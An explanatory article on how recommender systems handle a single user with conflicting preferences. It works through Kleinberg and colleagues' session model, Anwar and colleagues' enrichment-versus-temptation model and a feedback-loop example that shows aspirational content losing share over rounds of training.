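# Multiple preferences within one user and how recommender systems handle them

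## What it means for one user to have several preferences

A recommender system is software that chooses items from a large catalogue and ranks them for a user. Netflix has one for films and series, Spotify for music and podcasts, and Facebook, TikTok and X for the posts in a feed. Most learn from what people click, play and skip, and how long they stay. This works reasonably well for someone with a single steady taste, but one person may have several tastes on the same service, and they may conflict when what she picks in the moment differs from what she wishes she would pick.

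Ruth, an imaginary subscriber to a video service, finishes about twenty thrillers in a typical month. For about a year she has also wanted to watch lectures, mostly on history, but she starts only two a month and abandons one of them after ten minutes. She has a dozen more in her saved list. If a friend asked, she would sincerely say that she wants lectures to make up a larger share of what she watches.

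### From a log to a recommendation

The recommender works from the interaction log, the record of what the service showed Ruth and what she did. *Human bias in algorithm design* (Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2023) describes two basic ways to turn this log into recommendations. Content-based filtering recommends items that resemble Ruth's past choices, such as another thriller by the same director. Collaborative filtering recommends what people with similar choices went on to choose.

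Collaborative filtering often represents each user and each item as an embedding, a list of numbers, so that closeness between a user's list and an item's list predicts that the user will like the item. If two numbers were enough, one for suspense and one for instruction, a thriller might be (0.9, 0.1), a lecture (0.1, 0.9) and Ruth, based on her log, (0.9, 0.2). The software predicts how well an item suits her by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the products, which gives 0.83 for the thriller and 0.27 for the lecture. Real embeddings are much longer, and nobody labels their numbers, which training sets to whatever values best reproduce the log.

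Yang, Sobolev and colleagues (2019), in *How Intention Informed Recommendations Modulate Choices*, built a system of this sort for podcasts, and it is simple enough to follow all the way through. Picture a table with a row for every user and a column for every podcast channel. A cell holds 1 if the user subscribed to the channel and 0 if not. Training then looks for the embeddings that make this total as small as possible:

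$$\sum_{u,i} w_{ui}\,(p_{ui} - x_u \cdot y_i)^2 + \lambda \lVert \Theta \rVert^2$$

Here $p_{ui}$ is the 1 or 0 in the table, $x_u$ is the user's embedding, $y_i$ is the channel's, and their product is the prediction. The weight $w_{ui}$ is 1 where the user subscribed and 0.01 where she didn't, since a missing subscription is weak evidence (she may never have come across the channel). The last term penalises large numbers to keep the model from fitting noise in the data. For a new user, Yang and colleagues held the channel embeddings fixed and calculated hers directly from her subscriptions. The user's embedding is therefore only a summary of her log. Designers can also take behaviour very literally. Lacking real subscription records, the team used public iTunes reviews and ignored the star ratings, so even a one-star review counted as a sign of liking.

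Large platforms add more stages around this core. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026), a philosopher's account of recommenders and authenticity, describes four. Moderation removes forbidden items; a fast filter cuts what may be millions of candidates to about 500; a ranking model scores each of those; and a last pass adjusts the list as a whole, for instance by breaking up a run of posts from one creator. The ranking score is a weighted sum. In a simplified version that Brown reproduces, the probability of a "like" has weight 1, a comment 3 and a share 10, and expected viewing time has weight 4, while probable clickbait has weight −10 and probable low-quality news −7. The platform therefore ranks items by more than engagement (measured use, such as clicks and viewing time). But the negative weights reflect the platform's idea of quality, and the sum doesn't include Ruth's own opinion of how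 she spends her evenings.

### Why designers read behaviour as preference

Revealed preference is economists' term for the assumption that what people choose shows what they want. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) describes engineers as still relying on this assumption when they train modern recommenders.

There are decent reasons to rely on behaviour alone, and even *Behaviorism is Not Enough* (Ekstrand and Willemsen, 2016), an early short paper arguing against doing so, acknowledges them. Users produce behavioural data effortlessly through ordinary use, whereas getting them to rate things or answer questions is hard. Behavioural data also predict future behaviour, including purchases, very well. Morewedge and colleagues add that people often can't explain their own preferences, so questionnaires have limits too. Logs can also reveal preferences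 that users didn't know they had.

A log of past choices leaves out some of what a user wants. *Why Algorithm-Generated Recommendations Fall Short* (Morewedge, 2024) describes a hypothetical dinner app that uses a customer's past orders to suggest pizza on Monday, a burger on Tuesday, fried chicken on Wednesday, barbecue on Thursday and steak frites on Friday. Each suggestion is a proven favourite, but together they make a terrible plan for the week, and the customer would have said so if the app had asked.

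Several writers have tried to name the preferences that an app misses when it relies on behavior. Morewedge and colleagues use "normative preference" for what a person would rationally prefer. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used* (2024) uses the term "considered preferences" for the choices people would make with adequate information, more options and enough self-control. These definitions are all hypothetical. Nobody can observe what a perfectly informed and self-controlled user would choose, which is a large part of why engineers fall back on what users actually play.

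Spotify says it will prioritise return visits as well as time spent, according to Axios' *Spotify bets on taste as differentiator in the AI era* (2026). Return visits may well be a better signal than minutes, but they are still a measure of behaviour, and people also return to bad habits.

### Five ways for one account to look mixed

Ruth's month of thrillers with a few lectures could have at least five causes, and only one of them involves inner conflict. Each calls for a different response from the recommender.

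In the simplest case, a user has several compatible interests. *Multi-Interest Recommendation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) surveys research on such users. One viewer may enjoy romance, comedy and science fiction, and a single film may belong to several genres. The survey's example is *Life is Beautiful*, which is a romance, a comedy and a war film. The ideal list of recommendations includes some of each genre the viewer likes, roughly in the proportions she enjoys.

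A user's taste may also depend on the occasion. Li and colleagues mention a sports enthusiast who wants surfing in summer and skiing in winter. In a Spotify case study published by EPIC, a community of ethnographers who work in industry, a playlist that suits a person at work can mean something else at home with the children. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) models this formally by letting the same person have a different "type" in each session. If a user watches lectures on Sunday mornings and thrillers at night, the service should work out which occasion it is and serve that taste almost alone, because an even mixture would waste half the list every time.

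A user's tastes also change over time. Ruth may have had a lecture phase in the spring that has since ended. The scoring guide in *ClawRec* (2026), a recommender proposal, checks whether a user profile separates active needs from interests that are cooling, expired or suppressed, and from completed one-off tasks. For example, someone who watched six videos on tiling a bathroom has probably finished the job. In these cases, a recommender should ideally give older evidence less weight.

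Then again, the lectures may be her husband's. When several people share an account, the service should separate their histories and give each person their own recommendations. Any compromise between the two profiles would describe somebody who doesn't exist. (Telling from the log alone that two people are present is a hard problem in itself.)

The remaining case is Ruth, from the opening, who watches thrillers but wishes she watched more lectures. None of the remedies above works for her. A list in proportion to her history would hold about ten thrillers for every lecture, the ratio she is unhappy with. Matching recommendations to the occasion would give her thrillers at nine o'clock every night. Giving less weight to older viewing would remove lectures from her list, because she so rarely watches them. Separate profiles would help only if the service could tell which one should fill the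 front page. What she needs depends on what she would endorse on reflection, which may be as modest as a lecture at the top of the screen two evenings a week and thrillers without guilt on the others. The service probably has to ask her to find this out.

Real accounts can combine these, but some wrong diagnoses do more harm than others. If the service mistakes two compatible interests for a conflict, it nags Ruth unnecessarily. If it mistakes a conflict for drift, it stops showing her the lectures, and their absence from the next month's log appears to confirm the diagnosis.

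### Wants and shoulds

Psychologists call Ruth's predicament a want/should conflict. Bazerman, Tenbrunsel and Wade-Benzoni (1998), in *Negotiating with Yourself and Losing*, described it as a struggle between a want self and a should self, also called the impulsive self and the reflective self. Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2008), in *Harnessing Our Inner Angels and Demons*, defined the "want" as the option that gives more enjoyment immediately and the "should" as the one that gives more in total over all later periods. The standard model of why wants win is present bias. A person with present bias counts today's enjoyment in full and multiplies all later enjoyment by a factor β, well below 1, on top of the ordinary mild discount for delay. Suppose a thriller is worth 6 to Ruth when she watches it and 1 later, a lecture is worth 2 and then 8, and β is 0.4 (ignoring the mild discount). Choosing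 for tonight, she values the thriller at 6 + 0.4 × 1 = 6.4 and the lecture at 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 5.2, so she plays the thriller. Choosing today for tomorrow, she multiplies both totals by 0.4, gets 2.8 for the thriller and 4.0 for the lecture, and saves the lecture to her list. Tomorrow evening the first calculation applies again and she prefers the thriller, although her taste hasn't changed and she has learned nothing new about either programme.

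Researchers disagree about what produces the pattern. *Want-Should Conflict* (Bitterly, Mislavsky and colleagues, 2015) reviews several possible explanations, including competition between a fast, intuitive system 1 and a slower, deliberate system 2, and the tendency to think of distant events abstractly and near ones in concrete detail. The practical implication for a recommender is much the same under either explanation. A log of plays records choices made for right now, when the want self has the advantage.

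A "should" is not always what a person ought to get, because the definition in Milkman and colleagues doesn't specify which option is better overall. If the lecture's later value to Ruth were 4, it would still be the "should", but its total value would be 6 and the thriller's would be 7, so she would do better to watch the thriller. Bitterly and colleagues also note that some people indulge too little because they dislike feeling wasteful, although they think indulging too much is more common and usually more harmful.

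### What makes content aspirational

Aspirational content is content that a user, on reflection, wishes to consume but may pass over in the moment. The wish has to be the user's own.

Brown's account draws on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who separated first-order desires (wanting to do something) from second-order desires (wanting to have that want, and to act on it). Brown's example is a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents but, deep down, wants to paint. Law is respectable and her family approves of it, but it isn't her aspiration. A "should" in the sense of Milkman and colleagues can also fail to be an aspiration, because it depends on payoffs alone. They class a history documentary as a "should" compared with an action film partly because it might enrich the viewer's conversation or impress her boss, and neither benefit requires her to want to be someone who watches documentaries.

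So for Ruth the history lectures are aspirational. A course on pension planning isn't, because she has no wish to watch it, even though it would do her good. The opera recordings her sister keeps recommending aren't aspirational either, because only her sister approves of them. Aspirational content doesn't have to be highbrow. For a person who never stops working, an evening of silly comedy might qualify.

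Recommender researchers use "aspiration" more loosely. Yang and colleagues asked participants to tick the podcast topics they aspired to hear, and treated the ticks as their aspirations. *Choice of Implicit Signal Matters* (2022), also on podcasts, refers to users' "aspirational interests" and contrasts subscriptions with plays as signals to learn from. Ticks and subscriptions are both sensible ways to measure something that can't be observed directly, but both can instead reflect what people think they ought to like. A deeper problem, which Brown points out, is that some preferences take shape only when somebody asks about them. The lawyer might first notice her wish to paint when a colleague asks whether she always saw herself in law, in which case she had no fully formed aspiration for an earlier survey to find.

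### When words and behaviour disagree

Brown describes a viewer who scrolls past one video and stops for twelve seconds at the next. She may enjoy videos like that, or she may consider them a waste of time but have stopped because this one caught her eye. She may also have watched it out of hatred, or her spouse may have started talking to her. The log entry is the same in every case, and a system that learns from it will show her more videos like it.

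Ekstrand and Willemsen offer two possible explanations for a user who says one thing and does another. She may not understand her own desires, in which case the service should ignore her words and follow her behaviour. Or she may be dissatisfied with her behaviour and want to change it, in which case recommendations based on that behaviour reinforce it. They ask whether a recommender feeds people's "better or lesser selves", and they recommend asking users about their goals as well as observing what they do. They also cite a 2014 talk in which Neil Hunt of Netflix warned that the company's key measure, people watching films, could not be used to distinguish a viewer who gets value from the service from one who is addicted to it.

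A sceptic can always take the first branch and say that Ruth's lectures are just talk. We can't refute that by laying out the two branches or by imagining a user. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) notes that recommender researchers are returning to an old issue in welfare economics, whether to serve what people choose or what makes them better off. How much this choice matters depends on three factual questions. Do people's choices show distinct tastes, including conflicting ones? If so, does a recommender that learns from continued engagement (the user staying for another item or a longer session) weight those tastes wrongly, with too little weight on the aspirational ones? And can an interaction log settle either question, or do we need other evidence, such as a survey, an experiment or an instruction from the user?

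## Mathematical models of a user with conflicting preferences

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022; journal version in *Management Science*, 2023) models a platform whose only goal is to make its users happy but which can observe only their behaviour, and works out how badly it can serve them. The model sets aside the common complaint that the owners of recommender systems care more about advertising revenue than about users. The paper compares the platform to a party host who notices that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The guest may love chips and want more, or she may be hoping that somebody will move the bowl, in which case refilling it makes things worse. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would be fine.

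### A session in two parts

The model describes a feed, where items arrive one after another and the only decision is whether to stay for the next. Say that Ruth opens an app of short videos. Four numbers describe her situation:

- $v$ is the average value of an item to her reflective self, for as long as that self is still interested.
- $W$ is the value of her outside option, meaning what she would otherwise do with the time one item takes.
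- $q$ is the span, the probability after each item that her reflective self still gains from continuing.
- $p$ is the moreishness, the probability that an item makes her impulsive self continue automatically.

The impulsive self reacts first. If an item appeals to it, Ruth moves on to the next one, whatever her reflective self would prefer. If not, her reflective self gets to decide, and it leaves once it has had enough. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app in the first place, and it plans ahead, allowing for the time it expects to lose to the impulsive self. Kleinberg and colleagues count only the reflective self's gains as Ruth's utility. (Whether that self deserves the last word is a separate question.)

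The easiest way to calculate her utility is to split the session at the point when her reflective self wants to stop. Before then, both selves want to continue, so it doesn't matter which one is in control. She certainly watches one item, then a second with probability $q$, a third with probability $q^2$ and so on, so the expected number of items up to that point is $1 + q + q^2 + \dots = 1/(1-q)$. Each of these items adds $v$ to her utility and subtracts $W$.

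After that moment comes the overrun. Her reflective self wants to leave but can't until an item fails to appeal to the impulsive self. She watches one extra item with probability $p$, a second with probability $p^2$ and so on, which adds up to $p/(1-p)$. The model treats these items as worthless to her reflective self, so each one simply costs $W$. Putting the two parts together gives

$$\text{expected utility} = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}, \qquad \text{expected length} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

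If the utility would be negative, Ruth never opens the app and both numbers are zero.

Take $W = 1$, $v = 3$ and $q = 0.8$, and raise only the moreishness:

| Moreishness $p$ | Items per session | Ruth's utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 10/11 | 15 | 0 |
| above 10/11 | 0 | 0 |

From the first row to the third, Ruth's sessions almost triple while her benefit falls by nine tenths. The platform sees only the middle column, which looks like steady progress until she suddenly stops visiting. Kleinberg and colleagues call this going "cold turkey", and they remark that people who announce that they are deleting their accounts are often the heaviest users. The zero in the fourth row does not depend on the numbers in this example. They prove that when $v$ and $q$ are fixed, sessions lengthen with $p$ for as long as the user visits at all, so sessions are longest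 when she is indifferent between visiting and staying away.

Longer sessions can also mean that the user is better off. If $p$ stays at 0 and the span rises from 0.8 to about 0.93, Ruth again watches 14 items, but now she wants every one of them and her utility is 28. The platform therefore can't tell from an average session length of 14 items alone whether her utility is 1 or 28.

The size of the loss depends heavily on the assumption that overrun items are worth nothing. If each were still worth 0.8 to Ruth, the overrun at $p = 0.9$ would reduce her utility by only 9 × 0.2 = 1.8, to 8.2.

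The assumption that interest ends suddenly matters less. Kleinberg and colleagues also model interest that fades steadily, with each item worth a fixed fraction of the one before. Ruth's reflective self then picks a point after which it will leave at the first opportunity, and it sets that point earlier when the feed is more moreish. If each item is worth 0.8 of the last, and $v$ and $W$ are as before, sessions average 5 items at $p = 0$ and 6.1 at $p = 0.53$, then drop to 5.2 at $p = 0.54$ because she sets her leaving point earlier. Session length rises and drops several more times before she quits altogether, again just past $p = 10/11$. A platform raising $p$ might notice these drops, but it could easily mistake them for noise.

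### What the platform can vary

Real platforms can seldom adjust moreishness alone. They choose visible features, such as the topic, the length of the clips or whether the next one starts automatically, and each choice produces a combination of $p$, $q$ and $v$ that the platform can't see. Kleinberg and colleagues call the set of achievable combinations the content manifold. (In mathematics, a manifold is a curve, a surface or a higher-dimensional equivalent.) A platform that adjusts features to lengthen sessions is moving along this manifold, and whether Ruth benefits depends on the direction it moves.

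On some surfaces, moreish content is also better content. A thriller, for example, may be hard to stop watching partly because it is good. Suppose value rises with moreishness as $v = 3 + 0.8p$, with $q$ and $W$ unchanged. Ruth's utility is then highest at $p = 0.5$, where she watches 6 items for a utility of 11. Her utility at $p = 0$ is 10, so removing all the moreishness would hurt her slightly. But sessions keep getting longer up to about $p = 0.93$, where she watches nearly 19 items for a utility of zero. Engagement is therefore a good guide to her welfare only up to $p = 0.5$, because after that her sessions get longer as her utility falls.

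A platform can move around on the surface by mixing sources, which is directly relevant to a user with more than one taste. According to Proposition 3.3 of the paper, if the platform draws each item at random from several sources in fixed proportions, the feed behaves like a single source with the averages of their $p$, $q$ and $v$. This is because Ruth sees an item only after she has committed to it, so only the averages can affect her decision to continue.

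To isolate the effect of moreishness, suppose thrillers have $p = 0.9$, lectures have $p = 0.1$, and both have $v = 3$ and $q = 0.8$. With a feed of thrillers, she watches 14 items and gets a utility of 1. With a feed of lectures, she watches about 5 items and gets 9.9. An even mixture has $p = 0.5$, so she watches 6 items and gets 9. The mixture recovers nearly all of the lost utility, and does much better than the midpoint between the two feeds, which is about 5.4. This is because a long overrun requires an unbroken series of items that appeal to the impulsive self, and lectures scattered through the feed interrupt the series.

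The averaging is exact only if moreishness and span are unrelated across the sources, which the proof assumes. If thrillers have a span of 0.7 and lectures 0.9, the average is still 0.8, but three out of four times that Ruth's interest runs out, it does so on a thriller, which makes an overrun more likely to start. She watches 1.4 unwanted items on average instead of 1, and her utility is 8.6. The correction is small, but it lowers the user's utility whenever the moreish items are also the ones she tires of soonest.

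Kleinberg and colleagues also model break reminders as items, with low moreishness, little value and a high span. Adding them to a feed that is already easy to leave changes little, but in a very moreish feed they shorten sessions and can raise utility considerably.

### Why the longest session may not be the best

Suppose that the content giving the longest sessions differs from the content giving Ruth the most utility. By Theorem 4.1, the longest-session content must either be more moreish than the utility-maximizing content, or have a greater span and a lower value. If it is no more moreish, the overrun isn't longer, so the extra length must consist of items she still wants. If those items were also at least as valuable, the longest-session content would give her more utility too, which contradicts the assumption that the other content gives her the most.

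The combination of greater span and lower value is the less familiar problem. Raghavan (2022), in a summary also titled *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, gives the example of someone looking for a tutorial. She leaves once a clear video solves her problem, but keeps watching if the videos are confusing because she still hasn't got what she came for. With $p = 0$, so that the impulsive self plays no part, and $W = 1$, clear tutorials with $v = 9$ and $q = 0.5$ give 2 items and a utility of 16, while confusing ones with $v = 2$ and $q = 0.9$ give 10 items and a utility of 10. Rewarding longer sessions can therefore fail even a user with perfect self-control, so such a failure is not by itself evidence of inner conflict.

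Theorem 4.2 gives conditions under which maximising engagement does little harm. Suppose that moreishness never exceeds some number $\alpha$ anywhere on the manifold, and that the value of every kind of content lies within $\beta$ of a common figure $v_0$. Then the utility that the user loses when the platform maximises session length is at most

$$2\beta\,T^{*} + \frac{\alpha\,(v_0+\beta)}{1-\alpha}$$

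where $T^{*}$ is the expected session length with the content that is best for her. With $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both 0.1, $v_0 = 3$ and $T^{*} = 5$, the loss can't exceed about 1.3, against a utility of roughly 10. If $\alpha$ is 0.9 instead, the limit is about 29, which is more than she could have gained in the first place, so the guarantee is empty.

Low moreishness keeps overruns short, and roughly equal value rules out the muddled tutorials. A small curated library of lectures might satisfy both conditions, but the full range of videos people upload to a general platform is unlikely to.

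All of these results are deduced from assumptions about a hypothetical user. Kleinberg and colleagues refute the claim that a well-meaning platform can't go wrong by maximising use, since they give one coherent counterexample. They don't measure $p$, $q$ or $v$ on any actual feed, so the theorems don't establish whether harmful cases are common or rare.

### Runs of similar items and users who misjudge themselves

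Two of the model's assumptions are worth testing against what is known about people. The first is that items are independent, meaning that each comes from the same pool and what Ruth has just watched doesn't change how the next one affects her.

The marketing researchers Kaitlin Woolley and Marissa Sharif have evidence against this. In their studies, which the American Marketing Association (2023) summarises, consuming several similar items in a row increased people's desire for more of the same. They think this happens because the category comes to mind more easily, which leads people to believe it is more enjoyable. Fleischman (2021) quotes Woolley as saying that one would expect viewers to be ready to move on after an episode or two, but the viewers she studied wanted to keep watching.

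If moreishness builds up during a run, the model understates the overrun. If the chance of a first unwanted item is still 0.5 but the chance of each further one is 0.8, the expected overrun rises from 1 item to 2.5. The order of items then matters as well as their proportions. Ten thrillers followed by ten lectures would hold Ruth longer than the same twenty items interleaved. But the findings could also mean that a run of similar videos makes viewers enjoy them more, since viewers would want another video in either case. If so, the span has grown and the longer session is welcome.

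The other assumption is that the reflective self is sophisticated in the economists' sense, meaning that she foresees her own lapses. Ruth needn't know $p$, $q$ and $v$ separately, but she must correctly estimate what a visit is worth to her overall. Because she can, she quits at 10/11, and no platform in the model can push her below zero.

Without it she has no such protection. If she believes that $p$ is 0.5 when it is really 0.95, she expects a session of 6 items with a utility of 9, but gets 24 items with a utility of −9. People presumably learn from a few sessions like that, but Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that the users in their model never change, and they cite research suggesting that habit formation may be a major cause of overuse. They also point out that when a friend shares a video through another app, the viewer can be drawn in without deciding to visit. *The Burden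 of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, which contains their model as a special case, still assumes that a fully rational reflective self decides whether to engage. Users' ability to protect themselves by staying away may therefore be the most optimistic part of this family of models.

### Choosing from a menu

Ruth has to pick from rows of thumbnails on her video service. Kleinberg and colleagues extend their model to this case by letting the impulsive self take any preview that appeals to it. If each preview has a 10 per cent chance of appealing to it, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one of ten will. A longer menu also gives the reflective self better options when it chooses. In the cases the researchers plot, the menu that maximises session length tends to be longer than the one that maximises utility. They also construct a case where the order is reversed,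 because a user who fears being drawn in becomes pickier about when to stay.

Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, make the choice of item their main subject. Every item has two numbers for each user. Enrichment, $u$, is whatever the user really wants from consuming it, and the model leaves open whether that means her stated preferences, her long-term benefit or something else. Temptation, $v'$, is the item's pull on her apart from its worth. She picks the option with the highest choice score,

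$$\lambda u + (1-\lambda)\,v'$$

where $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is the weight she gives to enrichment at the moment of choosing. Her options always include something that the service didn't recommend, an outside option with an enrichment and a temptation of its own.

Suppose Ruth's $\lambda$ is 0.25, and consider two programmes that the service could recommend and two things she might do instead:

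| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| History lecture | 8 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Quiz show | 5 | 6 | 5.75 |
| Online gambling (outside) | 1 | 6 | 4.75 |
| Reading a novel (outside) | 7 | 2 | 3.25 |

On an evening when Ruth could gamble instead, she gambles if the service recommends only the lecture, and gets an enrichment of 1. If it recommends the quiz show, she watches that and gets 5. Recommending both also gives 5, because she chooses whatever scores highest. The paper illustrates the same point about good intentions with an anecdote. One of its authors ordered *Lawrence of Arabia*, which runs for nearly four hours, as a first DVD from Netflix and returned it unwatched four months later. The same author eventually watched it on a 15-hour flight with little else to do.

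Anwar and colleagues therefore aim to maximise the enrichment that users consume, on or off the service, rather than the enrichment of what the service shows them. Their rule is "locally greedy". In each round, the recommender calculates the average enrichment the user would get if it offered each item, given the possible outside options, and offers the item with the highest average. If gambling is the alternative on half of Ruth's evenings and the novel on the other half, offering the lecture yields 8 on novel evenings and 1 on gambling evenings, an average of 4.5. Offering the quiz show yields 5 every time, so the rule picks the quiz show. If gambling were the alternative on only one evening in five, the lecture would average 6.6 and the rule would pick it instead.

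They prove that making the best choice for the current round each time (the greedy choice) is also the best plan over any number of rounds, provided the recommender knows everything except which outside option will be available. The proof starts from the fact that a menu is equivalent to its highest-scoring item, so a plan is a sequence of single offers that branches according to whether the user accepts. If a plan opens with some other item, moving the greedy choice to the front, and the other item to its place further down, never reduces the total.

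The proof works because the only change from one round to the next is that a watched item leaves the catalogue. In the model, Ruth can't acquire a taste for lectures or grow tired of quiz shows. If a short, easy lecture tonight would make a longer one more tempting next week, a good recommender might accept a little less enrichment tonight, but the greedy rule never would. Leaving out changes in taste is a serious omission for someone who hopes to change what she likes.

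In this model, a single tempting but worthless item can draw the user away from everything better on the list. Under revealed preference, an extra recommendation can't hurt, because the user can ignore it. The best recommendation is also sometimes one that the user will turn down. If Ruth has an essay to write for an evening class, with an enrichment of 9 and a temptation of 1, its choice score is 3, so she would abandon it for either the lecture or the quiz show. The rule would offer her something dull enough that she closes the app and writes, so a company that earns its money from viewing time has no obvious reason to adopt it.

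Anwar and colleagues restrict the model to services such as YouTube and Netflix, where people choose what to watch. The session model fits social media feeds better, because seeing a post there is nearly the same as consuming it.

### Separating enrichment from temptation

A real service can't observe either number. Anwar and colleagues propose to infer both by comparing choices with ratings, assuming that people give enrichment more weight when they rate something than when they choose it. Suppose Ruth's weight on enrichment is 0.25 in choosing and 0.75 in rating. The lecture then has a choice score of 3.5 and a rating score of 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 2 = 6.5. Solving the two equations gives 8 for enrichment and 2 for temptation. In practice the service records her picks, not her choice scores, and it has to estimate the weights too. It therefore gives every user and every item two embeddings,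 one for enrichment and one for temptation, and adjusts them all together until the predicted ratings and choices are close to the recorded ones.

The justification for this assumption is that people reflect more when rating than when choosing. That seems reasonable for a considered score out of five, but less so for a quick thumbs-up. If the two weights were equal, ratings and choices would contain the same mixture of preferences, and no amount of data could separate them. Misjudging a weight also distorts the estimates. If the service takes Ruth's rating weight to be 0.75 when it is really 0.5, it infers an enrichment of about 5.8 for the lecture and 5.4 for the quiz show, instead of the true 8 and 5, which almost eliminates the lecture's advantage. The formula also doesn't account for people who rate a documentary highly because they feel they should have liked it.

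Outside options are harder still, because the service can detect that Ruth has left but not what she chose instead. Anwar and colleagues assume that the choice scores of these alternatives follow a bell curve, and that the service learns their average enrichment from users, perhaps through a brief survey. They also assume that an alternative's enrichment and choice score are independent.

That last assumption fails in the kind of case that motivates the model, where the most attractive alternative is the worst one. Ruth's two alternatives have an average enrichment of (1 + 7)/2 = 4. She accepts the lecture on half of her evenings, so the service would calculate its yield as half of 8 plus half of 4, which is 6, and would prefer it to the quiz show's 5. But she turns the lecture down only on the gambling evenings, so its true yield is half of 8 plus half of 1, which is 4.5, and the service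 should have picked the quiz show.

### Tests on simulated choices

Anwar and colleagues tested their recommender on 1,000 simulated users and 250 items, with 100 possible outside options. They set the typical weight on enrichment at about 0.25 for choices and 0.75 for ratings, and they made the more enriching items somewhat less tempting on the whole. Each run began with 25 rounds of random recommendations, followed by 50 rounds in which one of five recommenders selected 15 items per round. Each recommender ranked items by a different criterion: the new rule, enrichment alone, temptation alone, ratings or clicks.

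The new rule gave users the most enrichment in every scenario, whether it had full information or had to estimate the hidden numbers. When the platform's items were more enriching than the outside options, recommending by clicks or by pure temptation beat recommending by ratings or by pure enrichment, because it kept users away from the less enriching outside options. When the outside options were better, recommending by ratings and recommending by clicks both did harm by drawing users away from them. In this model, whether an engagement-driven recommender helps or harms users therefore depends partly on what they would otherwise be doing, which a platform's own logs don't record.

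With full information, the new rule's win does little more than check the theorem. The runs with partial information are a stronger test, because the method had to estimate enrichment and temptation from recorded ratings and choices. But the simulated users chose and rated items using the same formulas that the method was fitting. Another test replaced the bell curves for the platform's items with skewed ones and got the same ranking, but it did not change the outside options.

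*Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?* (2020), itself a simulation study, warns against claiming good real-world performance on the basis of good performance in simulation. *Simulation as Experiment* (2021) argues that simulations of recommenders should meet the standards of empirical experiments, and that many are hard to interpret or replicate because approaches vary and methods are poorly documented. Anwar and colleagues did publish their code, so others can at least vary the assumptions.

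Their other test uses data from MovieLens, a site where people rate films to get recommendations. The dataset contains 32 million ratings from about 201,000 users, but it doesn't record which films the site showed people or which of those they picked, so the team had to simulate this. They sampled some users and films, took 25 ratings from each user and treated each rating as one round of viewing. For each round, they generated the recommendations that a ratings-based system might have made at the time. If the film the user rated was not in their sample, they counted it as an outside option. They also assumed that MovieLens ratings reflect only enrichment, not temptation.

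They used this reconstruction to estimate how tempting each film was to each user, then treated the estimates as true and simulated 50 more rounds. The new rule again beat both recommending by ratings and recommending by clicks. The ratings came from real people, but no real person saw or chose from these recommendations, and the simulated viewers again followed the model's own formula.

The timestamps are weak evidence for even this much. Fan, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Our Model Achieves Excellent Performance on MovieLens*, examined 24,812 people who did all their rating on the site between 2015 and 2018 and rated at least 35 films. About 49 per cent of them entered all their ratings in a single day, and more than 85 per cent finished within five days. Since nobody watches 35 films in a day, they must have been rating films they had seen earlier, possibly years earlier, and the order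 of their ratings is only the order in which they filled in a web page. The site's own recommender also influenced which films appeared on that page. A "choice" that the fitted model attributes to a film's high temptation may have occurred because MovieLens put the film near the top of the list.

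## How learning from continued engagement can underweight aspirational content

Kleinberg and colleagues study how a user is affected when a platform lengthens her sessions. The share of her feed given to each of her tastes is a separate question that depends on how the recommender learns. If the recommender treats continued engagement as evidence of liking, it can reduce the share of lectures in Ruth's feed even though she still wants them and has never turned one down.

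### Counting items instead of visits

Suppose Ruth opens a video app 100 times, 50 times for a lecture and 50 times for entertainment. Her lecture visits last 2 items on average and her entertainment visits last 8. The log then holds 100 lectures and 400 entertainment videos, so lectures make up 20 per cent of it although they were the purpose of half her visits. (These figures are an illustration, as are all the figures about Ruth in this section.)

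A recommender that trains on one row per item will learn mostly from the entertainment videos. If it matches the mix in her feed to the mix in the log, it will show her four entertainment videos for every lecture. The example assumes that each visit has a single purpose, that the app satisfies it, and that every item counts equally.

Engineers can easily change how much an item counts. If they divide its weight by the number of items in the visit, all visits carry the same total weight and the split returns to half and half. But a thirty-second visit then counts as much as a whole evening, which may be a worse mistake. Counting minutes could instead give lectures the larger share. With lectures of 30 minutes and entertainment clips of 3, a lecture visit takes an hour and an entertainment visit takes 24 minutes, so lectures account for 71 per cent of her viewing time. The podcast recommender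 that Yang and colleagues built avoids the problem because its table has one cell per channel, however many episodes the user plays.

According to *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, behavioural signals over-represent fast, emotional reactions, especially where users produce them in large volumes, so algorithms learn reactive patterns. The counting example shows one way this can happen, because quick consumption produces more rows of data per hour. But it doesn't show that people put less thought into choosing the quick items. Someone who reads ten short news reports every morning may have thought hard about that routine.

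### When each round of training feeds the next

A single miscount would leave Ruth's feed lopsided but stable. The larger worry is that her next log will come from that lopsided feed, so the imbalance could grow.

If the chance of continuing is the same after every item, an average visit of 2 items implies a continuation probability of 0.5, and an average of 8 implies 0.875. Let the recommender start with equal shares. After each round of training, it multiplies each category's share by that category's continuation probability, then rescales the shares so that they add up to 1. If lectures have a share of $s$, their next share is

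$$s' = \frac{0.5\,s}{0.5\,s + 0.875\,(1-s)}$$

| Rounds of training | Lecture share of the feed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 36% |
| 2 | 25% |
| 3 | 16% |
| 4 | 10% |
| 5 | 6% |

Each round multiplies the ratio of lectures to entertainment by 4/7, even though Ruth's wishes stay the same. Her lecture visits end early, perhaps because one good lecture is enough for an evening, and the recommender counts this against lectures every time.

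The result depends heavily on the size of the gap. If lectures had a continuation probability of 0.8, their share after five rounds would be 39 per cent.

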